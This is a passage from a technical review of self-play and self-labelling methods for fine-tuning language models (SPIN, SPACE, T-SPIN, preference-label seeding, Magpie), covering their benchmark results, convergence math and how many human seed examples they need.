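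The speed of this process follows in one more step, although the derivation is not in the paper. Take two possible responses, $a$ and $b$, and measure how far the model's log-odds between them are from those of the demonstrations:

$$g_t=\log\frac{p_t(a\mid x)}{p_t(b\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(a\mid x)}{p_{\text{data}}(b\mid x)}$$

Writing the update for $a$ and for $b$ and dividing one by the other removes the normalising constant. Taking logarithms then gives

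$$g_{t+1}=\left(1-\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)g_t$$

Suppose an instruction has only two possible responses and the demonstrations give the first one 80% of the time. With $\lambda=2$, each round halves the gap in log-odds between the model and the demonstrations. A model that starts with a probability of 0.20 for the first response moves to 0.50, then 0.67, then 0.74. With $\lambda=1$, it would reach 0.80 in a single round. With $\lambda$ between 1/2 and 1, it would overshoot, but by less each time. At exactly 1/2, it would keep alternating between 0.20 and about 0.98, and below 1/2 the overshoot would grow each round. The idealised process therefore converges only for $\lambda$ above 1/2.

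Chen and colleagues set this coefficient ($\beta$ in their appendix) to 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5.0 for the last. At 0.1, the formula multiplies the gap by $-9$ each round. The first round would raise the probability of the first response to nearly 1, and the second would lower it to nearly 0. At 5.0, a round would close a fifth of the gap.

The experiment showed no such swings, probably because training stopped far short of the minimum that the formula assumes. Each round made two passes over the data at a very low learning rate, which also limited how far the model moved. Chen and colleagues recommend a larger $\lambda$ near the target for stability, and the formula supports this advice. But the formula doesn't describe their first three rounds, so its convergence can't explain why those rounds worked.

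### Four rounds of training

Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B-SFT-full, which Hugging Face made by fine-tuning the base model Mistral-7B on the dialogue collection UltraChat200k. They randomly sampled 50,000 prompts from that collection and used only the first exchange of each dialogue. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's responses, which doubled the training set to 100,000 pairs. By their timings, four rounds take about 36 hours on eight A100 processors.

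Each model was tested on the six benchmarks of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The table shows scores on three of them and the average of all six. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 58.14 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 60.80 |
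| SPIN, round 2 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 62.12 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 62.97 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | 63.16 |
| DPO | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | 61.31 |

GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of the total gain. MMLU and Winogrande, a test of common sense, fell slightly.

The average rose by 2.66 points in the first round, then by 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 in the next three. Chen and colleagues interpret the last figure as a sign that the model had reached its limit. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\lambda$ fiftyfold for the final one. Both changes hold the model closer to its previous version, so they may also have contributed to the slowdown.

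Longer training in the first round did not raise scores to the level of the second round. Most of the improvement came in the first two passes over the pairs. By then the model presumably ranked most demonstrations well above the responses it had written at the start, so it had little more to learn from those pairs. In a new round, the current model writes new responses, which reflect its remaining differences from the demonstrations.

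The DPO model in the table started from the same checkpoint and learned from about 62,000 preference pairs that GPT-4 had judged. SPIN came close to its average after one round and passed it after two, without any preference data. The two kinds of data also complemented each other. When Chen and colleagues applied DPO to the fourth-round model, they reported a further rise to 64.05, with a five-point gain on TruthfulQA. (The six scores they print for this model average 64.74, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.)

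### Who wrote the demonstrations

Chen and colleagues describe the demonstrations as human and the method as a way to get more out of human-annotated data. But they also state that UltraChat200k is a selection from UltraChat, a set of about 1.4 million dialogues produced with OpenAI's Turbo APIs. The 7-billion-parameter model in the main experiment therefore learned to imitate answers written by a commercial chat model. This is a form of distillation, and the 50,000 responses are not a human seed set.

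The published examples fit this origin. Like the Southampton answer, a demonstration about the economy of Horsham opens by disclaiming access to the latest data, as chat models often do. After three rounds, SPIN's model had learned to open its answer with the same disclaimer, but it still went on to forecast growth of 2.3% a year. It attributed this figure, which it had no means of checking, to a 2019 PwC report.

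Chen and colleagues write that SPIN lets a model improve without feedback from stronger models. No stronger model judged its responses during training, and the starting model had already trained on the same dialogues. But the target responses it was trained to match came from OpenAI's models. The comparison with DPO is therefore between using those models' answers and using their judgments.

SPIN's loss function would be the same if people had written the demonstrations, but the results might differ. Open Assistant's volunteers, for example, differed in style and knowledge, and another model's more uniform text may be easier for a language model to match. The main experiment provides no evidence either way.

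Later researchers have continued to describe the demonstrations as human. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes SPIN's preferred responses this way, even though it cites UltraChat as a source of responses from language models. A group that published two revised versions of SPIN in 2025 and 2026 calls its UltraChat data expert-annotated.

### Repeating the experiment

Shen and colleagues at NVIDIA ran SPIN independently to test a training toolkit. They used 50,000 UltraChat samples and a coefficient of 0.1, but started from the Mistral-7B base model and trained for a single round with one pass over the data. The resulting model scored 7.04 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.77 for their own supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat and 7.60 for supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

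SPIN's lead over supervised fine-tuning is modest, given that the paper treats a difference of 0.11 on this test as noise. Because the starting model had no earlier fine-tuning, the run shows that SPIN can replace supervised fine-tuning. It doesn't test whether SPIN improves a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, or whether further rounds help.

DPO's higher score also qualifies the comparison by Chen and colleagues. Their SPIN model scored 6.78 on MT-Bench after three rounds, while Shen and colleagues give a published score of 7.34 for Zephyr-7B-Beta, the DPO model that SPIN overtook on the leaderboard. The scores may not be strictly comparable, since Chen and colleagues measured the starting model at 5.94 and the published score for the corresponding fine-tuned model was 6.64. Even so, SPIN has outperformed DPO on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning but not in tests of conversation.

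The longest reruns of SPIN come from the group that developed the revised versions, which is separate from the Self-Instruct team. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of the same name, and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces T-SPIN. Each paper compares its method with SPIN, run for five rounds on 50,000 UltraChat examples. Each score below is an average over ten benchmarks, but the last two rows use a different set of ten from the other rows.

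| Method and model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| SPACE, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| SPIN, Zephyr-7B | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| SPACE, Zephyr-7B | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |
| SPIN, Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
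| T-SPIN, Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

SPIN improved all three starting averages, though by very little for Mistral-7B. Each average peaked in the third round and then fell by between 0.5 and 1.0 points. Chen and colleagues had seen small gains continue through the fourth round.

The falls are weaker evidence of instability than they look. The two Zephyr reruns are not independent, because their third-round scores are identical on all eight benchmarks they share. Their later scores diverge. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the fifth-round score is 11.75 in one paper and 22.88 in the other. That difference alone would change a ten-benchmark average by 1.1 points, more than any of the three falls.

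The reruns also suggest that supervised fine-tuning on these dialogues could still improve a model. Chen and colleagues found that one more pass over UltraChat200k lowered their model's average score from 58.14 to 57.23. But in the T-SPIN experiments, supervised fine-tuning on all 200,000 examples raised Zephyr-7B's average from 38.56 to 42.01, above SPIN's best score. It used four times as many demonstrations as SPIN, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better with equal data.

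### Stabilised versions of SPIN

In *SPACE*, Wang and colleagues trace SPIN's instability to its reliance on the gap between two scores. If the model's response is identical to the demonstration, the two terms in the loss cancel and the loss is $\log 2$ for every model, so the pair contributes no gradient.

This is correct for identical texts, but long responses are rarely identical. A model can match the distribution of the demonstrations and still answer a particular instruction in different words. The symmetry argument of Chen and colleagues then applies, and with the logistic loss the objective still has a definite minimum, because every other model has a higher loss than the matching one. Noise may be a bigger problem in practice, because near the target the average push towards the demonstrations disappears while chance differences between individual responses continue to move the model.

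The second problem the group found is easier to observe. During SPIN's first round, the gap between demonstrations and model responses widened as intended, but both became less likely than at the start, with the probability of the demonstrations falling more slowly. A loss that depends only on the gap allows this. Suppose training halves the probability of a demonstration and cuts that of the model's response to a tenth of its starting value. The loss is the same as if the demonstration had kept its probability and the response had fallen to a fifth, even though the model is now less likely to write the text it is supposed to imitate.

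SPACE treats the task as classification, so each response counts separately. In its standard form, with one generated response per demonstration, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(s(y))+\ell(-s(y'))\big],\qquad s(y)=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}$$

Both terms start at $\log 2$, for a total of 1.39. The total drops to 1.19 if both probabilities fall and to 0.88 if the demonstration keeps its probability, so training now favours the second outcome. Wang and colleagues prove that the minimum lies at $p_{\text{data}}$ and that a model that reaches it stays there. SPIN's idealised update has the same properties when $\lambda$ is 1, so the theoretical advantage over SPIN is smaller than the difference in scores might suggest.

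SPACE still scored higher, and it improved in every round on both models. On Mistral-7B, it raised GSM8K from 37.68 to 46.02, while SPIN ended at 34.70. As in the earlier finding, training for longer in the first round reached a plateau below the second round's scores. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the unchanging rejected responses. Generating three responses per demonstration instead of one helped in the first round (51.25 against 50.18), but made no difference to the average by the third. Responses from an updated model helped more than extra responses from the same model.

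T-SPIN adds a third response, $y_0$, which the starting model writes once before training begins. With the default settings, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}\right)+0.1\,\ell\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_\theta(y_0\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The first term favours the demonstration over the current response, as before. The second favours the current response over the original one, so training still has a preference to learn from when current responses have become hard to tell from demonstrations. This assumes that each round has improved the model. Without the second term, the final average was 41.79 instead of 43.47, though the method still did better than SPIN.

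T-SPIN also drops the reference model, which SPIN uses to score a response by how much more likely it has become since the start of the round. Under SPIN's score, a demonstration can score higher than the model's own response while the model is still more likely to write its own. Wang and colleagues found this mismatch in nearly half of the samples they examined. This doesn't necessarily mean that training has failed, because if the model matched the demonstrations perfectly, both responses would come from the same distribution, and the demonstration would be the less likely of the two about half the time.

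Dropping the reference has a drawback that the T-SPIN paper does not discuss. By the reasoning behind SPIN's update formula, the model that minimizes T-SPIN's first term assigns probabilities proportional to $p_{\text{data}}/p_t$. In the example with two responses, a model that had already reached the target of 0.80 would move back to 0.50. Stopping training early can avoid this, much as SPIN avoided the swings that its own formula predicts. But the first term does not guarantee that T-SPIN converges on the demonstrations, so such a guarantee cannot explain its good scores.

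T-SPIN's gains were also concentrated in two of the ten benchmarks. GSM8K rose by 14.8 points and IFEval rose from 2.76 to 31.08, which together made up almost nine tenths of the total improvement. The starting IFEval score is suspiciously low, since the Mistral-7B base model scored 23.63 in the SPACE experiments without any instruction training. Zephyr-7B may have been formatting its answers incorrectly, and self-play may largely have corrected that.

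Other teams have tried to stabilise SPIN by drawing rejected responses from a mixture of earlier models or by filtering those responses before training. All these methods, including SPACE and T-SPIN, leave the demonstrations fixed.

### The ceiling argument

A fixed target seems to limit how good the model can become. The argument has four premises:

1. In every pair, the demonstration is the preferred response, whatever its quality.
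2. Training comes to rest when the model's responses have the same distribution as the demonstrations.
3. The demonstrations do not change between rounds.
4. A model whose responses have the same distribution as the demonstrations gives answers that are, on average, as good as the demonstrations and no better.

SPIN therefore cannot settle on a model whose answers are better, on average, than its demonstrations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target "inherently imposes a ceiling" on performance, and they suggest changing the target during training to get past it. Wang and colleagues also leave changing targets to future work in both papers.

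The conclusion covers only instructions like those in the training set, so it does not imply a limit on benchmark scores. The 12-point gain on GSM8K, for instance, is weak evidence about the quality of the mathematics in the demonstrations, because learning to answer in a more careful style may have helped the model use knowledge it already had.

The fourth premise also assumes that the model samples its answers from its distribution. Suppose 80% of the demonstrations answer a certain question correctly and the rest make scattered mistakes. A model that matches them is right 80% of the time when it samples, but always right when it gives its most likely answer. If most demonstrations instead contain the same error, the most likely answer contains it too.

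Improving beyond the demonstrations requires information that they do not contain. The preference pairs that Chen and colleagues used after SPIN are one source, because GPT-4 could rate a response above anything in UltraChat. Self-rewarding training is not limited by demonstrations in this way by design, since the model's own response can be the preferred one. However, its labels are only as good as its judge, and a poor judge can make the model worse from round to round. SPIN always treats the demonstration as the better response, which avoids this kind of drift but also trains the model to reproduce the demonstrations' flaws.

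Those flaws can do harm well before the model reaches the ceiling. A model that is worse than its demonstrations on average may still answer some instructions better, and on those pairs SPIN trains it toward the worse answer. If the model is already better on average, training with SPIN should make it worse overall. Demonstrations that improved a 7-billion-parameter model in 2024 could therefore harm a stronger one.

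## How many seed examples are needed

The four founding methods started from seed sets whose sizes differ by a factor of nearly 300.

| Job of the seed | Method | Seed set | Generated from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in a prompt | Self-Instruct | 175 tasks | 52,445 instructions |
| Teaching a model to label text | Instruction backtranslation | 3,200 pairs | 502,133 candidate pairs, 41,821 kept |
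| Teaching a model to judge | Self-rewarding training | 1,630 judging examples, plus 3,200 demonstrations | 10,906 preference pairs |
| Fixed target | SPIN | 50,000 demonstrations | 50,000 responses per round |

The researchers chose these sizes without establishing that they were the minimum needed. Only the SPIN team tried smaller sets, and its smallest had 14,000 demonstrations. The counts also aren't comparable, because a Self-Instruct task only has to show GPT-3 what a task looks like, while a SPIN demonstration is a training example that the model has to learn to match.

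Whether a seed set is "enough" also depends on the test. It is enough to start a loop if the first round of generated data improves the model. A stronger test is that more seeds would add little. A developer deciding whether to pay for annotation may care more about whether the seeded model matches one trained on a full set of human labels.

### What a doubling buys

Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on between 100 and 51,200 examples from each of several datasets, as far as each dataset's size allowed, and measured the models' win rates against text-davinci-003. For each dataset they fitted the curve

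$$w=\alpha\log N+C$$

where $w$ is the win rate in percentage points, $N$ the number of training examples and $C$ a constant. A larger $\alpha$ means that additional data from that source helps more.

| Dataset | Main source of the answers | α |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selected pairs (Humpback) | Web pages | 6.95 |
| WizardLLM | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 5.69 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | GPT-4 | 5.40 |
| Vicuna | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 4.53 |
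| Open Assistant | Volunteers | 4.43 |
| LIMA | Experts and question-and-answer sites | 2.86 |
| Alpaca | An earlier OpenAI model | 1.99 |
| FLAN v2 | Language-processing datasets | 0.22 |

Li and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm, but it is probably 10. A 7B model trained on 100 selected pairs won 37.7% of comparisons. With $\alpha$ at 6.95, training on all 41,821 pairs would raise that to about 98% in base 2, 80% with natural logarithms and 56% in base 10. Base 2 is hardly possible, since GPT-4 won 95.3% on AlpacaEval. Natural logarithms would put the 7B model level with the 33B Humpback. Later experiments by Nguyen and colleagues also favour base 10. Quadrupling their ClueWeb pairs from 3,200 to 12,800 raised a 7B model's win rate by 2.8 points, while the predicted rise is 4.2 points in base 10 and 9.6 with natural logarithms.

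In base 10, $\alpha$ is simply the gain from ten times as much data, and a doubling gains $0.30\alpha$. Going from 3,200 Open Assistant answers to 6,400 would buy about 1.3 points, and the next 1.3 points would take another 6,400 answers. Doubling the self-selected pairs would buy about 2.1 points. To gain ten points, a developer would need about 180 times as many Open Assistant answers, or 27 times as many self-selected pairs. (With natural logarithms, a doubling would buy 3.1 and 4.8 points.)

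On a logarithmic curve, more data always helps, but each further gain of the same size takes more data than the last. Li and colleagues found no sign of saturation at 40,000 generated examples in either the 7B or the 65B model.

These runs varied the number of training examples but not the number of seeds. The same 3,200 seed pairs trained the models that labelled and selected the web text for every point on the Humpback curve. The curve therefore shows the effect of more generated data with the seed set held fixed. A smaller seed set might have produced worse instructions and a worse selector, but the experiments didn't test this.

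Chen and colleagues ran the first round of SPIN on seed sets of 14,000, 26,000 and 50,000 demonstrations, making one pass over each. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, and the average benchmark score rose with each increase in size. By comparison, two further passes of ordinary supervised fine-tuning over the full UltraChat200k gained no more than one point.

But the starting model had already trained on all of UltraChat200k, so even the smallest run drew on about 200,000 dialogues. The larger sets also meant longer training. At 64 examples per step, one pass takes about 220 steps for 14,000 demonstrations and 780 for 50,000. Since a second pass over the same 50,000 pairs also improved the model, some of the benefit of more demonstrations may have come from the extra steps.

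### More examples or better ones

The differences in $\alpha$ suggest that the content of the examples matters at least as much as their number. The best-controlled comparison in the table is between Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT4, which share their instructions but have answers from different models. Changing the correctness and style of the answers raised $\alpha$ from 1.99 to 5.40. Li and colleagues credit WizardLLM's advantage over Vicuna to more varied instructions, although those datasets also differ in other ways. With FLAN v2, ten times as much data would add only a fifth of a point, probably because its tasks come from research benchmarks and are unlike most users' requests.

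LIMA's $\alpha$ deserves less weight because the dataset has only 1,000 examples, which covers the two smallest standard sample sizes, 100 and 800. A low $\alpha$ also doesn't prove the data is poor, because $\alpha$ measures how fast a model improves, not how well it does with its first hundred examples.

Among three 33B models trained on Open Assistant data, more annotation from the same volunteers also did not guarantee a better model. Guanaco, trained on 9,000 examples, won 65.96% of comparisons with text-davinci-003. A model fine-tuned on 161,000 examples, eighteen times as many, won only 54.97%. Reinforcement learning on the larger collection raised the win rate to 66.52%, about level with Guanaco. The teams trained their models differently, so the amount of data isn't the only thing that changed.

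### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known case for small seed sets comes from LIMA, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 hand-picked demonstrations. Its developers proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use when interacting with people.

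The argument for a small seed begins with that claim about pretraining. If a base model has already learned from pretraining how bread goes stale and how to explain it, it still needs to learn to answer a question instead of continuing it with more questions. That behavior is much the same whether the question concerns bread or tax law, so a few varied examples can teach it, and further examples would mostly be redundant. Applying this argument to a self-generating process also requires assuming that a model that has learned this behavior can write, label or judge new training data well. LIMA provides no evidence for that assumption, since its developers did not use the model to generate more data.

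*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) sorts the supporting evidence into three kinds. Researchers have adapted base models by training them on few examples, by changing few parameters (often less than 1% of the total), or by changing only the prompt. The prompting results bear most directly on the claim about pretraining, because a model that follows instructions without any change to its parameters must already have had the necessary knowledge.

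The argument is weaker where it assumes that a pretrained model lacks only the right format. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested this with Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models of several sizes, using benchmarks with objective answers instead of a judge's preferences. Performance followed a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples, much like the curves for pretraining. On mathematics and on questions that require several linked facts, a handful of examples taught the models the right style, but more examples raised their scores much further. Post-training also made models better at using new knowledge to answer multi-fact questions.

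If some abilities take thousands of examples to bring out, a developer still has to find those examples, even if the model had the abilities all along. A defender of the hypothesis may be right that they were already there, but the practical conclusion that a few examples are enough would not hold for them.

Li and colleagues contrast their scaling runs with the hypothesis, because adding high-quality data kept improving the model well beyond a few thousand examples. Their evidence is less direct than the benchmark results, because the uncorrected win rates may partly reflect longer answers.

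### Measuring how much has to be added

Part of the dispute comes from vague words such as "knowledge" and "format". Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace them with a measure of information. They define a task $T$ by its inputs, its outputs and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task at performance $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

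For school mathematics at 90% accuracy, the program would presumably be very long, because it would have to understand English and plan a solution. Now give the program access to a pretrained model with parameters $\theta$. The complexity becomes

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model without counting its parameters towards the length. The hypothesis then says that for many useful tasks the first quantity is large and the second is small.

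Nobody can compute either minimum exactly, but any program that works sets an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs for mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, using models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each program's length included any compressed fine-tuning data, small set of extra parameters or compressed prompt it contained. Programs of 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks.

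The 3,200 backtranslation seeds average 1,220 characters each, counting both the instruction and the response. If a language model can compress such text to one bit per character, 1.2 million bits would hold about 980 pairs, which is close to the size of LIMA. This estimate is rough because the compression rate is only a round figure for illustration.

People may still need to write more than 980 examples, because the measure counts only the length of the finished program and not the work of finding it. Someone might have to sift a million examples, or run a long training process, to find the thousand that work best. LIMA's developers selected their examples by hand, which is also human input that the measure doesn't count.

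The number of seed examples needed also depends on the starting model. A model with only pretraining could perform well on these tasks, but reaching its best performance typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, much shorter programs were enough to reach the same level. A seed set large enough for an instruction-tuned model may therefore be too small for a base model, and many recent seed experiments start from instruction-tuned models.

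### Preference labels in small amounts

Two groups have directly reduced the number of preference labels. *Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) starts with Mistral-7B after supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat. Its main experiment uses 2,000 (3.3%) of the roughly 60,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback as seed labels. The model is first trained on these labels with DPO. It then writes two responses to each new instruction, and its implicit reward, the quantity $\beta s(y)$ from the DPO loss, determines which one is labelled as better. DPO on these self-labelled pairs produces the next model.

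The loop needs this seed because the model and its reference start out identical, which makes the implicit reward zero for every response. If the two already differ, the loop can run without seed labels. With Mistral-7B-Instruct as the model, its base model as the reference and no seed labels, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 10.14% to 11.59%. The program treats the 10% of pairs the model is least confident about as possible mistakes and trains on them less strongly, to limit the effect of wrong labels later.

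The experiment that varied the seed kept the instructions for the later rounds the same. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 7.58%.

| Seed labels | DPO on the seed alone | After two self-labelled rounds |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 (0.8%) | 7.85% | 10.36% |
| About 1,000 (1.7%) | 7.68% | 12.36% |
| 2,000 (3.3%) | 9.03% | 16.23% |
| About 6,000 (10%) | 11.37% | 18.52% |

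In this experiment, the number of labels needed depended on the goal. About 500 were enough to start the loop, although DPO on those labels alone had barely changed the model. About 1,000 were enough to beat Zephyr-7B-Beta, which has the same base model, was trained on all of UltraFeedback and scored 11.75%. At 6,000, more labels were still helping.

Zephyr learned from a fixed set of responses by other models, while the seeded model trained on fresh responses of its own over two rounds. Much of the seeded model's advantage may come from that difference, so the comparison does not show that the other 59,000 labels were worthless. A fairer comparison would run the same loop from all the labels, and the rise between 2,000 and 6,000 labels suggests that doing so would improve results further.

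Results also depended on which labels were drawn. With three random sets of 2,000 labels, Kim and colleagues got corrected win rates of 16.23%, 13.77% and 16.38% after two rounds. The gap between the best and worst draws is larger than the gain from doubling 500 labels to 1,000. The uncorrected win rates hardly differed, at 19.7% to 20.1%, so the draws may have affected the length of the responses more than how often the judge preferred them. The other seed sizes had only one draw each, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

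The loop added much less to stronger models. With 2,000 labels, DPO on the seed data raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 21.40% to 24.17%, and self-labelled rounds raised it to 25.03%. Phi-3-14B went from 26.51% to 27.70% and then to 28.77%. These models had already been through much more post-training than the Mistral model, so they probably had less to learn from self-labelling based on a small set of preferences.

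Kim and colleagues call the seed labels human, but GPT-4 assigned the labels in UltraFeedback. The experiment therefore measures how well training works with a small number of preferences, but it provides little evidence about human preferences in particular. People who disagree with one another might produce noisier labels, and a model that learns from its own confident guesses could then need more seed examples.

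### Fifteen percent of the human labels

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence on that point in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, because three of their four datasets contain human judgments. They trained a separate reward model on 15% of the available labels and had it label the remaining pairs.

The reward model gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. At first, it retrains only on pairs in which one answer scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. When too few such pairs remain, it uses pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.3, even if both scores are high or both are low. Training ends when neither rule yields enough pairs. The table shows how often the reward model agreed with the original labels on test pairs, averaged over Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 13B.

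| Dataset | 15% of labels | After self-labelling | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness of answers) | 57.5% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| Summarize (summaries of posts) | 59.0% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| StackOverflow (votes on answers) | 67.6% | 70.0% | 69.4% |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4's labels) | 63.5% | 72.4% | 73.3% |

Self-labelling closed nearly all of the gap, and in five of the twelve combinations of model and dataset it beat training on all the labels. The pattern was similar for human and GPT-4 labels, so the earlier result probably doesn't depend on the labels coming from a machine. When Huang and colleagues used the reward models to train language models, the win rates broadly followed the reward models' accuracy.

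The 15% seed is still large. Assuming the full published collections, it contains roughly 11,500 comparisons for HH-RLHF and 17,500 for the summaries, about two and three times the largest seed in the previous experiment. The pipeline also used human choices beyond the seed. Huang and colleagues set aside 30% of each dataset for supervised fine-tuning and trained the starting model on the responses that annotators had preferred there. The seed was 15% of a further 65%. In all, the seeded pipeline used human choices from about 40% of each human-labelled dataset, compared with 95% for the fully labelled pipeline.

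Human labels also remained useful. Huang and colleagues increased the human-labelled share of HH-RLHF, let the reward model label the rest, and report that this beat training on all the human labels alone. A developer who relies on self-labelling might therefore still gain from buying more human labels, and even one who can already afford every label might benefit from self-labelling.

Both experiments reduced the number of judgments while keeping the range of instructions. Kim and colleagues supplied 58,000 further UltraFeedback instructions over the three rounds of their main experiment, and Huang and colleagues kept all the answer pairs and hid only the verdicts. Neither group tested a seed that covered only a few kinds of request. The results show that a few thousand preferences can be extended to a wide collection of existing prompts, but not that a few thousand examples are enough when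 the prompts must also be generated from the seed, as in Self-Instruct.

### How accurate a starting judge must be

Huang and colleagues also address in theory how good a seed must be to start a loop. They assume that the first reward model is right more than half the time, both overall and when it is confident. They argue that each round then maintains or improves the model's accuracy, which therefore settles at or above its starting level.

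These assumptions are not enough to support the conclusion. Suppose a reward model is right 68% of the time overall, but its selected labels are right only 55% of the time. Both figures are above half, yet training on those labels could easily make the model worse. The selected labels must be good enough to improve the present model, and that standard rises as the model gets better. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the gains were usually largest in the first round and smallest in the second, when another set of easy pairs added little and in one case lowered accuracy. They acknowledge that a rigorous analysis is still missing.

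The 50% threshold also applies only when a judge chooses between two answers that are equally likely to be the better one. Zhu and colleagues' self-rewarding loop failed with a judge that agreed with GPT-5 on 72.1% of single answers, and a judge that approved every answer would have agreed more often. Seed examples have to make a judge more accurate than the simplest guess for the task, which may be right half the time for pairs but much more often for single answers.

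The number of human seeds worth collecting also depends on price. Huang and colleagues estimate that a human comparison costs about 67 cents and one from GPT-4o a little over one cent, so a developer could buy around 50 machine labels for the price of one human label. Human seeds are therefore worth collecting mainly where the machine's labels are wrong or miss something, and buying more human judgments on easy cases would be a poor use of money.

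### What large developers have used

The number of human-annotated examples varies greatly between developers' published recipes. Llama 2 Chat (2023) used 1.4 million, out of a total of 5.7 million examples, according to Li and colleagues. NVIDIA reported in its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) that it had used only about 20,000 to turn its base model into an assistant, half for supervised fine-tuning and half as preference data. More than 98% of the data for these stages was synthetic.

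NVIDIA's 20,000 human examples are about a seventieth of Llama 2 Chat's human data, but that count leaves out some human work. NVIDIA generated its first synthetic data with an existing chat model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, and the count excludes the human input to that model's post-training. It also excludes the work of designing prompts and filters.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek used a small seed differently in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first fine-tuned its base model on thousands of "cold-start" examples of long reasoning, some of which were outputs of an earlier model, cleaned up by human annotators. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning, largely on problems whose answers a program could check. The resulting model generated about 600,000 reasoning examples, which DeepSeek combined with about 200,000 examples of other kinds for another round of fine-tuning.

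The cold-start examples served mainly to make the reasoning readable, since the earlier model had mixed languages and been hard to follow. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis's claim that a few thousand examples can set a format. The gains in mathematics and programming came largely from checked answers, which could correct the model far more often than any annotator. For tasks without such a check, the recipe gives no reason to expect that a seed of the same size would be enough.

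## Training loops that start without human seed examples

A training loop that works without human seed examples must use something else in their place, such as a program that checks answers, a model already trained on human labels, unlabelled human text, or prompts written by the designers. Researchers have built seedless methods for writing instructions, labelling text, judging responses and setting problems, and each uses a different mixture of these replacements.

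### Instructions from a nearly empty prompt

*Magpie* (2024) gets a chat model to write tasks without showing it any examples, unlike Self-Instruct, which used 175 tasks to show GPT-3 what a task looks like. Chat models are trained on conversations in which special markers show where the user's and assistant's turns begin. Magpie's prompt ends just after the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model is likely to continue with a user's request. The model then answers the request, which completes a demonstration.

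Models fine-tuned on at most 400,000 of these demonstrations outperformed the official aligned versions, which were trained on more than 10 million samples. But Magpie can do without a seed set only because it distills a model that has already learned in post-training what users ask. A base model has had no such training, so it is unlikely to treat the marker as the start of a request.

The researchers also gave up some control over the subjects of the instructions. *Magpie* reports that its data could make models worse at reasoning tasks because few of the generated instructions involved reasoning. The team therefore added a separate set of reasoning instructions. Open Assistant's seeds had a similar gap, but a developer can inspect a seed set and fill the gap before generating anything.

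### Unpaired questions and answers

*CYCLE-INSTRUCT* removes the seed pairs from instruction backtranslation. A program splits a text collection into paragraphs and labels each one a question if it contains a question mark and an answer otherwise. A model then rewrites each paragraph as a clear question or a coherent answer, using a fixed prompt for each type. This produces a set of questions and a set of answers that are not paired with each other.

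Two copies of one base model then train each other. The forward model answers the questions, and the backward model learns to recover each original question $q$ from the generated answer $\hat a$. The backward model next writes a question $\hat q$ for each answer passage $a$, and the forward model learns to reproduce the passage from it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{backward}}=-\sum_{q}\log p(q\mid \hat a),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{forward}}=-\sum_{a}\log p(a\mid \hat q)$$

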